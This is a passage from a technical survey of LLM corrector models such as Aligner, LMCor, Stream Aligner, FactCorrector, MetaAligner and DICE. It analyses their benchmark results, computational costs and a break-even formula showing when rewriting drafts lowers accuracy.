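In all of these methods, much of the supervision comes from whoever wrote the answer key, but the key can't be used to check whether the reasoning is sound. An explanation that multiplies Ralph's four hours by eight days also arrives at 32, and a filter that checks only the final answer would keep it as a model correction, whereas a careful human editor would reject it.

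### Drafts from one model, corrections for another

A corrector can be used on drafts from a stronger model than the ones that wrote its training drafts, as Aligner is with GPT-4. The stronger model will usually make fewer mistakes, and they may differ from those in the training data.

Welleck and colleagues tested the corrector trained on GPT-Neo's drafts on wrong programs written by an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. On the four arithmetic datasets, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.9%, so the corrector fixed about 40% of the wrong programs, compared with 57% of GPT-Neo's. A corrector trained on GPT-3's own drafts fixed 52%. On GSM8K, the two correctors fixed 13% and 14%. Training on drafts from the model being corrected therefore helped, but not by much on the harder GSM8K problems.

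In these tests, the corrector rewrote only incorrect drafts, which requires knowing which drafts are incorrect. If it rewrote every draft and broke 10% of GPT-3's correct programs, as it did with GPT-Neo's, it would fix 6 out of every 100 programs and break about 8, making GPT-3's results slightly worse. The actual break rate could be higher or lower. But a corrector that helps a weak model can harm a strong one even if it edits both equally well, because the strong model produces more correct answers for the corrector to break.

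Aligner sometimes improves unfamiliar models more than models whose drafts it was trained on. On BeaverTails, Aligner-7B's net win rate for harmlessness was 30.3% with Claude 2, which supplied no training drafts, compared with 15.9% with Vicuna-7B and 7.4% with Llama2-7B-Chat, both of which did. Perhaps harmful text looks much the same whichever model writes it. Improvements in factual accuracy may transfer less well. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4 was the only upstream model whose answers became less reliable after correction, by 0.2% to 1.2% depending on Aligner's size.

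CoBB and DICE avoid much of the mismatch by collecting drafts from the model whose outputs they will correct. The developer has to pay for those drafts and may need to collect new ones whenever the vendor replaces the model.

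## Designs that change what the corrector reads and when it acts

Aligner reads one finished draft, relies only on its own weights, and applies one fixed standard for a better answer. Other developers have built correctors that read several drafts, work on one sentence at a time, use retrieved evidence or take a list of goals. Most of these changes increase the computation needed for each answer.

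### Several drafts at once

LMCor first prompts PaLM-62B with a description of the task and a few worked examples. PaLM writes one draft by always taking the most probable next token, and four more by random sampling. T5, a small Google model with 250 million parameters, then takes the source text and all five drafts as a single input and writes the final answer. T5 learns to do this from the task's ordinary training set, with PaLM's drafts added to every example.

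Vernikos and colleagues first checked how much a corrector could gain from using several of PaLM's answers. They sampled ten answers for each sentence in a grammar test and again used the reference answer to select among them. One method picked the sample closest to the reference, like the reranker described earlier. The other took the best wording at each place where the samples differed. Both methods beat an 11-billion-parameter grammar correction model, the best at the time. PaLM's samples therefore often contained the right edits, but a corrector must learn which edits to use.

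The table compares LMCor with the large model alone and with the same T5 model fine-tuned on the task without drafts. F0.5 combines precision, the share of a system's edits that are correct, with recall, the share of needed edits that it makes, and gives more weight to precision. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. The translation drafts came from XGLM, a 2.9-billion-parameter model, instead of PaLM.

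| Task and measure | Large model alone | T5 alone | LMCor, one draft | LMCor, five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction, F0.5 | 59.9 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Restaurant descriptions, ROUGE-2 | 35.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 45.6 |
| News summaries, ROUGE-2 | 10.5 | 17.0 | 16.4 | 16.5 |
| English to German, BLEU | 17.3 | 23.3 | 24.5 | 25.2 |

LMCor beats the large model on every task. Its gains over T5 alone, which are a better test of whether the drafts help, are much smaller. It scores 3.1 points higher than T5 on grammar, 1.8 higher on translation and 0.3 higher on restaurant descriptions, but 0.5 lower on summaries.

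Surprisingly, the extra information made the summaries worse. Vernikos and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of PaLM's summaries, and perhaps to the length of the input. To test the first explanation, they trained a corrector on drafts from Pegasus, a specialised summariser. With these better drafts, the corrector scored 23.8, far above T5 alone but no better than the 23.9 that Pegasus scored by itself.

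A corrector trained to read only the drafts, without the list of facts, still scored 44.5 on the restaurant task. PaLM's drafts must have already contained most of the facts, and much of what the corrector learned was probably the wording of this dataset's descriptions.

The four extra drafts raised the grammar score by only 0.01, but an operator billed by the token would pay for about five times as much output from the large model. LMCor did make the system less sensitive to its prompt. Across three sets of worked examples, PaLM's grammar score ranged from 56.2 to 59.9, while the corrected score ranged only from 62.3 to 62.9. LMCor also worked on drafts from other sizes of PaLM, though its gains shrank as the drafts got better.

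A developer needs a fair amount of training data to benefit from LMCor. With 1,000 examples, LMCor beat T5 alone by 15 points on grammar but made PaLM's drafts worse. LMCor needed 10,000 examples to match PaLM.

### One sentence at a time

Stream Aligner corrects each sentence before the upstream model writes the next one. One of its printed training examples asks for the remainder after dividing the base-12 number 1531 by 8. The example gives two sentences as settled text and then a correction of the third, so in use the process would go like this:

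1. The upstream model writes that it will first convert the number to base 10. The sentence is fine, so the corrector copies it, and the software adds the copy to the answer.
2. The upstream model reads the question and that sentence, and writes that it will multiply each digit by the right power of 12 and add the results. The corrector copies this too.
3. The upstream model writes out the sum and gets 2989. The corrector replaces the sentence with the full working, 1728 + 720 + 36 + 1 = 2485.

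The upstream model then continues from 2485, because its own wrong total is no longer in the text. If Aligner had received the finished answer instead, it would have had to fix the total and then redo every later step itself. (In this case 2989 and 2485 both leave a remainder of 5, so a test that checks only final answers would give no credit for the correction.)

Since the upstream model does the rest of the reasoning, the size of the corrector should matter less. The mathematics results support this. *Stream Aligner* found that, with Llama3-70B-Instruct as the upstream model, its 2-billion-parameter version did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Aligner. The same team trained both correctors, and some of its members had worked on the original Aligner. An 8-billion-parameter Stream Aligner raised the same upstream model's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, or about 25 more right answers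 on a test of 700 questions. A 70-billion-parameter version raised it by 3.6 points after 15 rounds of correction, so making the corrector almost nine times larger added only 0.1 points.

The corrector's size mattered more when the upstream model was weaker. With Llama3-8B-Instruct upstream, the 2-billion-parameter corrector gained 6.1 points and the 8-billion-parameter corrector gained 11.3, though the smaller one took about half as long.

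The results for helpfulness and harmlessness are much less convincing. The abstract gives gains of 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness for the 2-billion-parameter version on Llama2-70B-Chat. Both figures are net win rates from round 7 of a table that covers rounds 0 to 10. In six of the seven earlier rounds, the corrected answers were less harmless than the originals, by as much as 32.7%. Helpfulness peaked at 76.1% in round 3 and fell to 9.9% by round 10. The designers attribute this fall to answers becoming too wordy, and the swings between rounds to an unstable evaluation. An operator would have to choose the number of rounds in advance, and nothing in the table explains why seven should be right.

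The table also lists a baseline for Aligner of 21.3% and 7.2%. Ji and colleagues report the same figures for Aligner-2B on HarmfulQA, but Stream Aligner's test questions come from a different collection, so the two systems may have been tested on different questions.

Correcting one sentence at a time is faster. With the same upstream model and correctors of equal size, Stream Aligner took 20% less time per token than Aligner and produced its first token in a tenth of the time. Total time also depends on the length of the answer. The method requires an upstream model that can continue a partial answer it did not write, which not every commercial API allows.

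### Retrieved evidence

None of the designs described so far gives the corrector new facts. DICE's small model writes an analysis before its answer, but it relies on facts learned in training, whereas FactCorrector, from IBM Research, looks facts up.

One design uses a critic that first splits the draft into short claims and replaces pronouns with names, so that each claim makes sense by itself. It then searches the web for passages about each claim. A language model estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and how strongly. The critic combines these estimates with information about how the passages relate to one another to calculate the probability that each claim is true. A claim counts as true if its probability is above 0.5, false if it is below 0.5, and unverified if it is exactly 0.5. A second model receives the draft, the false and unverified claims, and the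 relevant passages, and rewrites the draft. The cycle repeats until enough claims count as true or a rewrite brings no improvement.

*FactCorrector* reports a test on 200 answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. About half the answers in the collection were human posts, and the rest were deliberately wrong answers from a language model. The test measured factual precision (the share of claims that the evidence supports) and compared the full system with simply telling the same model to fix the answer from memory.

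| Model used for correcting and scoring | Original answers | Rewritten from memory | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

For three of the four models, rewriting with evidence was hardly better than rewriting from memory. The designers suspect that the models' training data included similar forum posts. Evidence mattered more for short biographies, where rewriting from memory lowered precision for Granite and gpt-oss, but FactCorrector raised it for all four models.

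The scores need careful interpretation because the critic that guides the rewriting also scores the result, so the system is partly learning to produce answers that this critic scores highly. The scores also vary with the model that does the checking. In the first column, precision for the same 200 answers ranges from 0.62 to 0.78, a spread of 0.16, which is not much smaller than FactCorrector's average gain of 0.21.

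Human readers who checked 30 corrected answers found less favorable results. Before correction, the answers had on average 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 right ones. FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims. It kept 60.9% of the right ones and failed to preserve 27.7%, with the rest only partly preserved or invalid. Per answer, that is about 1.6 errors fixed and 1.2 true claims lost. Dropping a true claim is less serious than making it false, but it still matters to a user who wanted a full explanation.

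Another test used 100 short claims that were all true, with evidence that included passages contradicting them. A separate judge model decided whether each claim still meant the same thing after "correction". FactCorrector preserved the meaning in 87% of cases with Mixtral, 78% with Granite and 60% with Llama. RAC, a similar method that Li and Flanigan published in 2025, preserved it in 77% with Llama. RAC checks each claim only against the passages found for that claim, whereas FactCorrector pools all the passages connected to it, so FactCorrector may be more likely to check a true claim against contradictory evidence.

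FactCorrector takes many model calls because it compares every claim with every passage, so five claims and eight passages make 40 pairs. Its main version also uses large models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, to do the rewriting. A smaller corrector with 5 billion parameters, trained on about 14,000 examples from the same collection, needs only one call per answer. Its gain in precision, divided by the average of the scores before and after, was between 0.08 and 0.25, compared with 0.27 to 0.36 for the full system. It gained less on questions from other sources.

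### Several goals in one corrector

A developer who wants something other than Aligner's mix of helpfulness and harmlessness has to retrain the corrector. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts the goals in the prompt instead. Its template contains an instruction to improve an answer on a list of named objectives, each with a short description.

MetaAligner builds its training data from pairs of answers with a separate preference for each objective. Suppose answer A is more honest, answer B is more helpful, and the two are equally truthful. Aligner's format would need one of them to be the draft and the other the correction. MetaAligner gets three examples from the same pair: rewrite B as A for honesty, rewrite A as B for helpfulness, and rewrite one as the other for equal truthfulness. The corrector can lower its loss on such data only by using the objectives in the prompt.

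Training has three stages: copying drafts, then the equal pairs, then the pairs with a better and a worse answer. Yang and colleagues removed the first two stages in turn. Removing the copying stage is a second test of the warm-up that Ji and colleagues proposed, which seems to help little here. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter MetaAligner's average win rate against reference answers fell from 80.8% to 80.0% on one dataset and from 49.8% to 49.3% on another. Removing the equal pairs lowered the win rate by about 3.5 points on each.

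Yang and colleagues tested correctors of 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on drafts from ten models. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, before and after correction. For honesty on UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, correction raised the win rate by an average of 11.5 points with the smallest corrector, 34.4 with the middle one and 43.8 with the largest. The smallest corrector raised Claude 3 Sonnet's honesty win rate by only 2.7 points and lowered its harmlessness on another dataset by 3.8 points. GPT-4 also supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, so the correctors may have learned those preferences along with honesty.

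Yang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Aligner on a single objective per dataset. On those objectives, it performed about as well as MetaAligner. Aligner scored 81.9% for helpfulness and 52.4% for following instructions, while MetaAligner scored 82.0% and 51.3%. MetaAligner was ahead on every other objective. Training one corrector for several goals therefore reduced its performance very little on any single one.

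Because the goals are written as text, an operator can add one that never appeared in training. Yang and colleagues added six goals to the prompt, one after another, while correcting answers from Llama2-70B-Chat. The 7-billion-parameter corrector raised the win rate for specificity by 25.2 points, for readability by 17.5 and for factual accuracy by 14.5. But goals can conflict. Adding fairness made the answers less readable and less factual.

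Any corrector built on a language model may already have some of this flexibility. When Ji and colleagues told an ordinary Aligner to put helpfulness first, its corrections of GPT-4 beat its usual ones by a net 21.7%. Telling it to put harmlessness first changed almost nothing (0.2%), probably because it already did so.

### Training cost and running cost

Interpreting "training resources" as memory exactly reproduces Ji and colleagues' ratios for aligning a 70-billion-parameter model, 11.25 for DPO and 22.5 for RLHF. In a common set-up, a parameter being trained takes 16 bytes to store the weight, its gradient, a high-precision copy and the optimiser's running averages, while a frozen parameter takes 2 bytes.

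- Aligner trains one model, at 16 bytes per parameter. For 7 billion parameters, that is 112 gigabytes.
- DPO trains one model and keeps a frozen copy for reference, at 18 bytes. For 70 billion parameters, that is 1,260 gigabytes, or 11.25 times as much.
- RLHF trains the language model and a second model that predicts its reward, and keeps a frozen reference copy and a frozen reward model, at 36 bytes. That is 2,520 gigabytes, or 22.5 times as much.

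The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only memory, which determines how many processors a developer needs, not how long they run. It also holds only if DPO updates every weight. If DPO trained a small set of added parameters instead, the 70-billion-parameter model could stay frozen at 140 gigabytes, only 1.25 times the figure for Aligner. If the corrector were trained the same way, the ratio would return to about ten.

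Yang and colleagues measured training time, but only for a 7-billion-parameter upstream model. Aligner-7B took 237 GPU hours, a multi-objective form of DPO took 406, and a multi-objective form of RLHF took 1,892. DPO and RLHF therefore took 1.7 and 8 times as long as Aligner, compared with memory estimates of 1.125 and 2.25 times Aligner's. The multi-objective forms probably take longer than the ordinary ones, but RLHF also has to generate answers throughout training, and memory estimates don't include that time, so Ji and colleagues, if anything, understate the time saved.

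A bigger problem is that the comparison with RLHF and DPO used only Alpaca-7B, so it doesn't show whether a 7-billion-parameter corrector can replace that training for a 70-billion-parameter model. When Aligner-7B corrected Llama2-70B-Chat, its net win rate for helpfulness was 5.2% on BeaverTails and −6.6% on HarmfulQA. Llama2-70B-Chat had already been through RLHF, so it may have been hard to improve, but the result gives little support for replacing training with a corrector at this scale.

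The computation saved in training must also at least offset the extra computation needed for every answer. Llama2-70B-Chat's answers average 286 in length before correction and 210 after. Suppose these lengths are in tokens and the question has 50 tokens. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes.

| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Operations |
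|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream, 70 billion parameters | 50 | 286 | 47 trillion |
| Corrector, 7 billion parameters | 336 | 210 | 7.6 trillion |

The corrector adds about 16% to the number of operations. With Llama2-7B-Chat as the upstream model (269 tokens before correction, 202 after), the same calculation gives 4.5 trillion operations for the draft and 7.3 trillion for the correction. The correction takes more computation than the draft because the corrector is just as large and has to read the draft as well as write an answer.

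That can still be worthwhile if the alternative is a much larger model. Ji and colleagues found that Llama2-13B-Chat with a 13-billion-parameter Aligner was only slightly worse than Llama2-70B-Chat. By the same method, the pair needs about 21 trillion operations, less than half as many as the larger model alone.

Users will notice the delay more than the extra computation. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model writes 30 tokens a second and the corrector 100, so that the draft takes 9.5 seconds and the correction 2.1. Without a corrector, the first words appear almost at once and the last after 9.5 seconds. Aligner waits for the full draft, so the screen stays empty for 9.5 seconds and the answer is complete after 11.6. If the first sentence were 25 tokens long, a corrector that works sentence by sentence could show its first words in less than a second.

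The same figures give a rough estimate of how many answers a corrector can rewrite before it has used more computation than training the large model would. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. One pass over 50,000 examples of these lengths would take about $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ operations for the corrector and $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ for DPO on the 70-billion-parameter model, including its frozen copy. Each correction takes 7.6 trillion operations, so the two totals would be equal after about two million answers. With three passes over the training data, they would be equal after about six million. A popular chat service could produce that many answers within days, but a small company's internal tool might never do so.

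## When the draft is better than the corrector

A corrector that rewrites every draft can help a weak upstream model and harm a strong one. A short calculation gives the draft accuracy above which rewriting does more harm than good.

### The break-even point

Suppose a share $p$ of the drafts are right. The corrector has a fix rate $f$, the share of wrong drafts it makes right, and a break rate $b$, the share of right drafts it makes wrong. Out of all the answers, $(1-p)f$ go from wrong to right and $pb$ go from right to wrong, so accuracy changes by

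$$\Delta = (1-p)f - pb$$

This is positive only when

$$p < \frac{f}{f+b}$$

A corrector with $f = 0.30$ and $b = 0.05$ fixes 30% of wrong drafts and breaks 5% of right ones. If 60% of the drafts are right, it fixes 12 answers in every 100 and breaks 3, a gain of 9 points. If 95% are right, it fixes 1.5 and breaks 4.75, a loss of 3.25 points. It breaks even at a draft accuracy of 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. This corrector is six times as likely to fix a wrong draft as to break a right one, but at 95% accuracy there are 19 right drafts for every wrong one. To break even there with the same fix rate, it would need a break rate of about 1.6%.

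Writing $p^*$ for the break-even point, the same formula becomes

$$\Delta = (f+b)(p^* - p)$$

Correction therefore moves accuracy towards $p^*$ from either side, covering a fraction $f+b$ of the distance. A corrector that always copies the draft has $f+b=0$ and changes nothing. If a corrector instead ignores the draft and answers the question itself, with the same accuracy $a$ whether the draft was right or wrong, its fix rate is $a$ and its break rate is $1-a$. Then $f+b=1$, so the system is exactly as accurate as the corrector alone.

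In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split accuracy in the same way to study models that revise their own answers. (They call $1-b$ the "confidence level" and $f$ the "critique score".) They had eleven models answer the GSM8K word problems, then gave each model every question again along with its first answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 81.3% to 84.0%, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo broke a smaller share of its right answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo (3.2% compared with 4.4%), but it also fixed a smaller share of its wrong ones (23.9% compared with 33.8%). At these rates, both models break even at an initial accuracy of about 88%, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo started below that.

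Repeating the correction doesn't undo the damage. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that if $f$ and $b$ stay constant, accuracy after $t$ rounds is

$$p_t = p^* + (1-f-b)^t\,(p_0 - p^*)$$

If drafts start at 95% accuracy, the corrector from the example lowers that to 91.8% after one round and 89.6% after two, and accuracy keeps falling towards 86%. Yang and colleagues call this limit an upper bound, but it is a lower bound for a system that starts above it. They estimated the two rates from a single round of self-correction, and the formula then closely predicted accuracy in the next few rounds. They also found that changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy.

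### Better drafts leave harder mistakes

The fix rate and the break rate depend on the drafts as well as the corrector. A strong upstream model gets the easy questions right, so its mistakes are mostly on hard questions and the fix rate should fall. It also correctly answers some questions that the corrector can't, which could raise the break rate. Either change lowers the break-even point.

This can turn a predicted gain into a loss. When the drafts are 80% accurate, a corrector with the rates above should raise accuracy by 2 points. If it fixes only 15% of these harder mistakes, it lowers accuracy by 1 point instead.

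Welleck and colleagues' arithmetic corrector had a lower fix rate on GPT-3's programs than on GPT-Neo's. The results are less consistent when models correct their own drafts. On GSM8K, Yang and colleagues found that the fix rate fell from 14.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 model to 7.5% for the 72-billion-parameter version. It also fell between the small and large DeepSeek models, but rose slightly between the two Llama 3 models. These comparisons are less direct than Welleck and colleagues' because the corrector's size changed along with the drafter's.

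An operator therefore needs to measure both rates on drafts from the model they plan to use, and again whenever the vendor updates it. This requires a large test set. If 95% of the drafts are right, a 500-question test contains only 25 wrong drafts, and fixing one more of them raises the measured fix rate by 4 percentage points.

### Swapping in a stronger upstream model

Vernikos and colleagues tested this directly with LMCor. They trained it on grammar corrections drafted by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, then gave it drafts from a smaller and a larger PaLM without retraining. Scores are given as F0.5, the grammar measure used earlier.

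| Upstream model | Drafts alone | LMCor, one draft | LMCor, five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 48.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| PaLM 62B | 59.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| PaLM 540B | 65.4 | 63.6 | 65.2 |

The drafts' scores differ by almost 17 points, but after correction from a single draft they differ by only about 2. LMCor moves every model's score towards its own level, which greatly improves the 8-billion-parameter model's score and lowers the largest model's. The break-even formula doesn't strictly apply because F0.5 isn't a share of right answers, but linear interpolation between the last two rows gives a break-even score of about 63 for one draft.

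The loss nearly disappears when the corrector reads five drafts. Agreement between the drafts may help it identify reliable edits. The remaining difference of 0.2 points is too small to mean much, but the extra computation brings no improvement over the uncorrected draft.

The output also moved towards the corrector's own level when Vernikos and colleagues used LMCor on restaurant descriptions by Codex, an OpenAI model. The ROUGE-2 score rose from 34.2 to 44.8, but the network inside LMCor scores 45.3 on this task without any drafts.

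A corrector pulls drafts towards the quality it can reach alone, which is higher for a larger model. With 11 billion parameters, LMCor did much better on grammar, but its lead over the same network trained without drafts shrank from 3 points to 0.5, so the drafts were adding little.

### The same pattern in machine translation

Machine translation researchers encountered this problem earlier, as the systems they were correcting improved. WMT, an annual machine translation conference, held a competition where teams trained automatic post-editors on human corrections and tested them on new translations. The main measure was translation edit rate (TER), roughly the number of edits per 100 words needed to turn a translation into the human-corrected version, so lower is better. The table combines results from *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Negri and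 colleagues, 2018) and *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Federmann and colleagues, 2019). Phrase-based systems are an older kind of statistical translator that neural networks replaced.

| Year and languages | Translation system | TER of drafts | Drafts needing no change | Best system's effect on TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, English to German | Phrase-based | 24.5 | about 15% | −4.9 |
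| 2017, German to English | Phrase-based | 15.6 | 45.0% | −0.3 |
| 2018, English to German | Phrase-based | 24.2 | 15.0% | −6.2 |
| 2018, English to German | Neural | 16.8 | 25.2% | −0.4 |
| 2019, English to German | Neural | 16.8 | 25.2% | −0.8 |
| 2019, English to Russian | Neural | 16.2 | 61.4% | +0.4 |

Post-editors made large improvements to poor drafts and very small ones to good drafts. In the English-to-Russian task, where most drafts were already perfect, every submission made the translations worse on average. The 2018 comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the neural drafts came with less than half as much human-corrected training data as the phrase-based ones. But the German-to-English drafts from 2017 were phrase-based and also hard to improve, which suggests that the quality of the drafts mattered more than the type of system that produced them.

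On the phrase-based drafts in 2018, the best system, from Microsoft and the University of Edinburgh, improved 1,111 sentences and made 331 worse. On the neural drafts, the same team's system improved 150 and made 107 worse, so its ratio of improvements to damage fell from 3.4 to 1.4. It also changed a much smaller share of the neural drafts, only 31%, although about 75% needed some change.

Some of that harm may not be real, because TER penalises any change to a sentence that the human editor left alone, even a harmless rewording. When Chatterjee and colleagues also accepted matches with an independent translation, the best system's score on the phrase-based drafts improved more than that of the uncorrected drafts, so some of the system's unnecessary edits were probably acceptable.

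### A re-test of Aligner on reasoning

The DICE paper, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compares DICE with its own versions of Aligner and CoBB, trained for the comparison. The upstream model was a compressed Qwen2.5-72B, and the correctors were small Qwen2.5 models. Every final answer had to follow an XML template with labelled fields for the reasoning and the result, and an answer in the wrong format counted as wrong. The table gives the percentage of right answers with half-billion-parameter correctors on school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), Chinese medical exams (MedQA) and yes-or-no questions that take several steps (StrategyQA).

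| Test | Small model without drafts | Aligner | CoBB | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.6 | 46.2 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| MATH | 12.4 | 48.6 | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 57.6 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| MedQA | 45.2 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| StrategyQA | 59.0 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 78.2 |

Aligner scored only 46.2% on GSM8K. Yang and colleagues measured 95.7% for Qwen2.5-72B when answers were scored regardless of format. If the drafts here were about that good, Aligner must have made at least half of the correct ones wrong, even if it fixed none of the wrong ones. Its answers were almost always in the right format, so formatting doesn't explain the loss.

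Comparisons with the upstream model are harder to interpret. When Qwen2.5-72B had to write the XML, with two examples in the prompt, it got 61.8% on GSM8K and 4.2% on MATH, mostly because of formatting errors. So nearly all of DICE's reported improvement over the large model comes from fixing the format. DICE's 95.2% on GSM8K is about what the large model gets without any formatting rules.

A cleaner test used drafts from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that followed the template every time on three of the benchmarks. The correctors had 1.5 billion parameters and had been trained on drafts from Qwen2.5-72B.

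| Test | GPT-4.1-mini alone | With Aligner | With CoBB | With DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.2 | 55.2 | 90.4 | 97.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 82.8 | 81.4 | 80.4 | 82.8 |
| StrategyQA | 83.0 | 75.1 | 73.8 | 81.2 |

Aligner and CoBB lowered GPT-4.1-mini's scores on all three benchmarks. DICE left the scores about the same, with differences of about four questions each on GSM8K and StrategyQA.

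Aligner's problem on GSM8K seems to be that it hardly used the drafts. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored between 51.0% and 55.2% whichever of the four upstream models wrote the draft, even though one of them, Llama-3-8B, scored 76.4% by itself. The same small model trained without drafts scored 46.4%. Aligner was therefore close to the imaginary corrector that ignores the draft and answers the question itself.

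The training data probably explain why. For GSM8K and MATH, *DICE* used each benchmark's own worked solutions as Aligner's targets. Those solutions weren't edits of the drafts, so training on them did little to teach the corrector to copy. For CommonsenseQA and MedQA, where Aligner did much better, the targets were just the chosen option and its text, which a corrector can easily copy from the draft.

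This makes the re-test more informative about Aligner's training objective than about the Aligner that Ji and colleagues built. Their training targets were mostly edits of the drafts, and their correctors were larger and learned from many more examples, as the re-test used only 1,000 training questions per benchmark. The re-test does show that training on drafts and right answers isn't enough to make a corrector preserve what is already right.

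### Teaching the corrector to copy

The simplest remedy is to include correct drafts in the training data, with the draft's own answer as the target. Yang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama2-7B to revise its own answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. When trained only on correct drafts, the model copied nearly every answer and fixed only 1.0% of the wrong ones. When trained only on wrong drafts, it reversed nearly every answer. It fixed 98.9% of the wrong answers but changed 98.7% of the correct ones to wrong, so accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%.

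A mixture of the two worked better, raising accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%. The corrector fixed 57.8% of wrong drafts and broke 16.3% of right ones, so its break-even point was 78%, compared with 64% for a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. In the best mixture, about 40% of the drafts were right. This result supports the earlier explanation of why Welleck and colleagues' corrector broke so many right GSM8K programs.

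The exact proportion of correct drafts in training may not matter much. *DICE* trained four correctors on MATH with 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% correct drafts and tested each with four upstream models. The average scores were 60.5%, 63.8%, 63.0% and 63.1%. *DICE* concludes that more correct drafts suit stronger upstream models, but GPT-4.1-mini, one of the strong ones, did best at 50%. With 500 test questions, differences of a point or two could easily be chance, so only the drop at 25% looks meaningful.

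If caution reduces a corrector's break rate and fix rate in the same proportion, it makes a harmful corrector less harmful but can't make it useful. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B to be more confident in its GSM8K answers, its break rate fell from 8.3% to 6.5% and its fix rate fell from 44.9% to 32.9%, so the break-even point stayed at about 84%. A prompt to look for mistakes raised both rates and lowered the break-even point to 68%.

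### Analysing the draft before answering

In DICE, the corrector writes out its reasoning about the draft before it answers. This small model writes its own training examples. When it gets a question wrong, the developers show it the right answer as a hint and let it try again. They then put the reasoning and the answer into the required template.

Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples comes first, but it has a weakness. In the MATH examples, for every token of the final answer there are about 25 tokens of formatting and 135 of reasoning. The answer therefore makes up less than 1% of the tokens that training tries to predict, although it is the part that matters most. A second stage uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning:

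1. The corrector writes 16 outputs for the same question and draft.
2. Each output gets one point for the right format and one for the right answer. The reasoning earns nothing by itself.
3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and divides by the spread of the scores.
4. Training makes the outputs with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable.

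Reinforcement learning, the second stage of DICE's training, helps a little. With 1.5 billion parameters, the DICE corrector reached 75.6% on MATH with fine-tuning alone, 73.2% with reinforcement learning alone, and 78.8% with both. Even without reinforcement learning, its score was almost twice that of the Aligner of the same size, which scored 38.6%.

The analysis may not explain this difference, because CoBB also did well on mathematics and isn't trained to analyse drafts. In this comparison, CoBB's positive examples came from Qwen2.5-72B, the model that wrote the drafts, so they probably resembled the drafts closely. DICE's small model was given the draft when it wrote its reasoning. Both correctors, unlike Aligner, could therefore learn to reuse the draft. A fairer test of the analysis would train Aligner on the same right answers in the large model's wording.

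*DICE* reports that its corrector turned a right draft into a wrong answer on fewer than 2% of questions in every benchmark. That figure is $pb$, a share of all questions, so the corrector can do little harm on GSM8K, but it also has few wrong drafts to fix. If about 4% of the drafts are wrong and the corrector makes right drafts wrong on 2% of all questions, it has to fix half of the wrong drafts to keep accuracy from falling.

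DICE may also have broken some of GPT-4.1-mini's right answers on MATH. By itself, the model followed the template 78.6% of the time and got 67.4% right, so about 86% of its correctly formatted answers were right. DICE raised format accuracy to 99.4% but content accuracy only to 69.4%. Either the model had got most of the badly formatted problems wrong, or DICE broke some right answers while fixing the format.

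### Correcting only suspected errors

Another remedy is to send a draft to the corrector only when something suggests that it is wrong. Suppose a detector flags a share $r$ of the wrong drafts and a share $q$ of the right ones. The fix rate becomes $rf$, the break rate becomes $qb$, and the break-even point is

$$\frac{rf}{rf+qb}$$

For the corrector with $f=0.30$ and $b=0.05$, a detector that catches 80% of wrong drafts and wrongly flags 10% of right ones would raise the break-even point from 86% to 98%. When 95% of drafts are right, this turns a loss of 3.25 points into a gain of about 0.7 points. A detector that flags drafts at random flags right and wrong ones at the same rate ($r=q$), so it leaves the break-even point unchanged.

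This calculation is a little optimistic because it assumes that the corrector introduces errors into flagged correct drafts no more often than into other correct drafts. But the corrector may be more likely to change correct answers that the detector wrongly flags, since both models may make errors on the same answers.

The best results come from detectors that use the correct answers. Welleck and colleagues, for example, used an answer key to pick out wrong drafts, and Yang and colleagues found that repeated self-correction with a perfect detector approached 100% accuracy. But a model that can keep trying until its answer matches the key will get many questions right by guessing, and it needs at most two tries on a yes-or-no question.

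Errors are much harder to detect without an answer key. For the 2019 translation competition, a team from Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, trained a classifier to predict whether each draft needed no editing, light editing or heavy editing. They put the prediction in front of the draft as a special token, so that the post-editor would leave good drafts alone. Their system was among those that failed to improve the English-to-Russian drafts. Even with such a token, the post-editor can still change a good draft, whereas skipping the corrector guarantees that the draft stays the same. Code is more promising, because parsers and test suites can find some errors without an answer key.

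### Choosing between draft and correction

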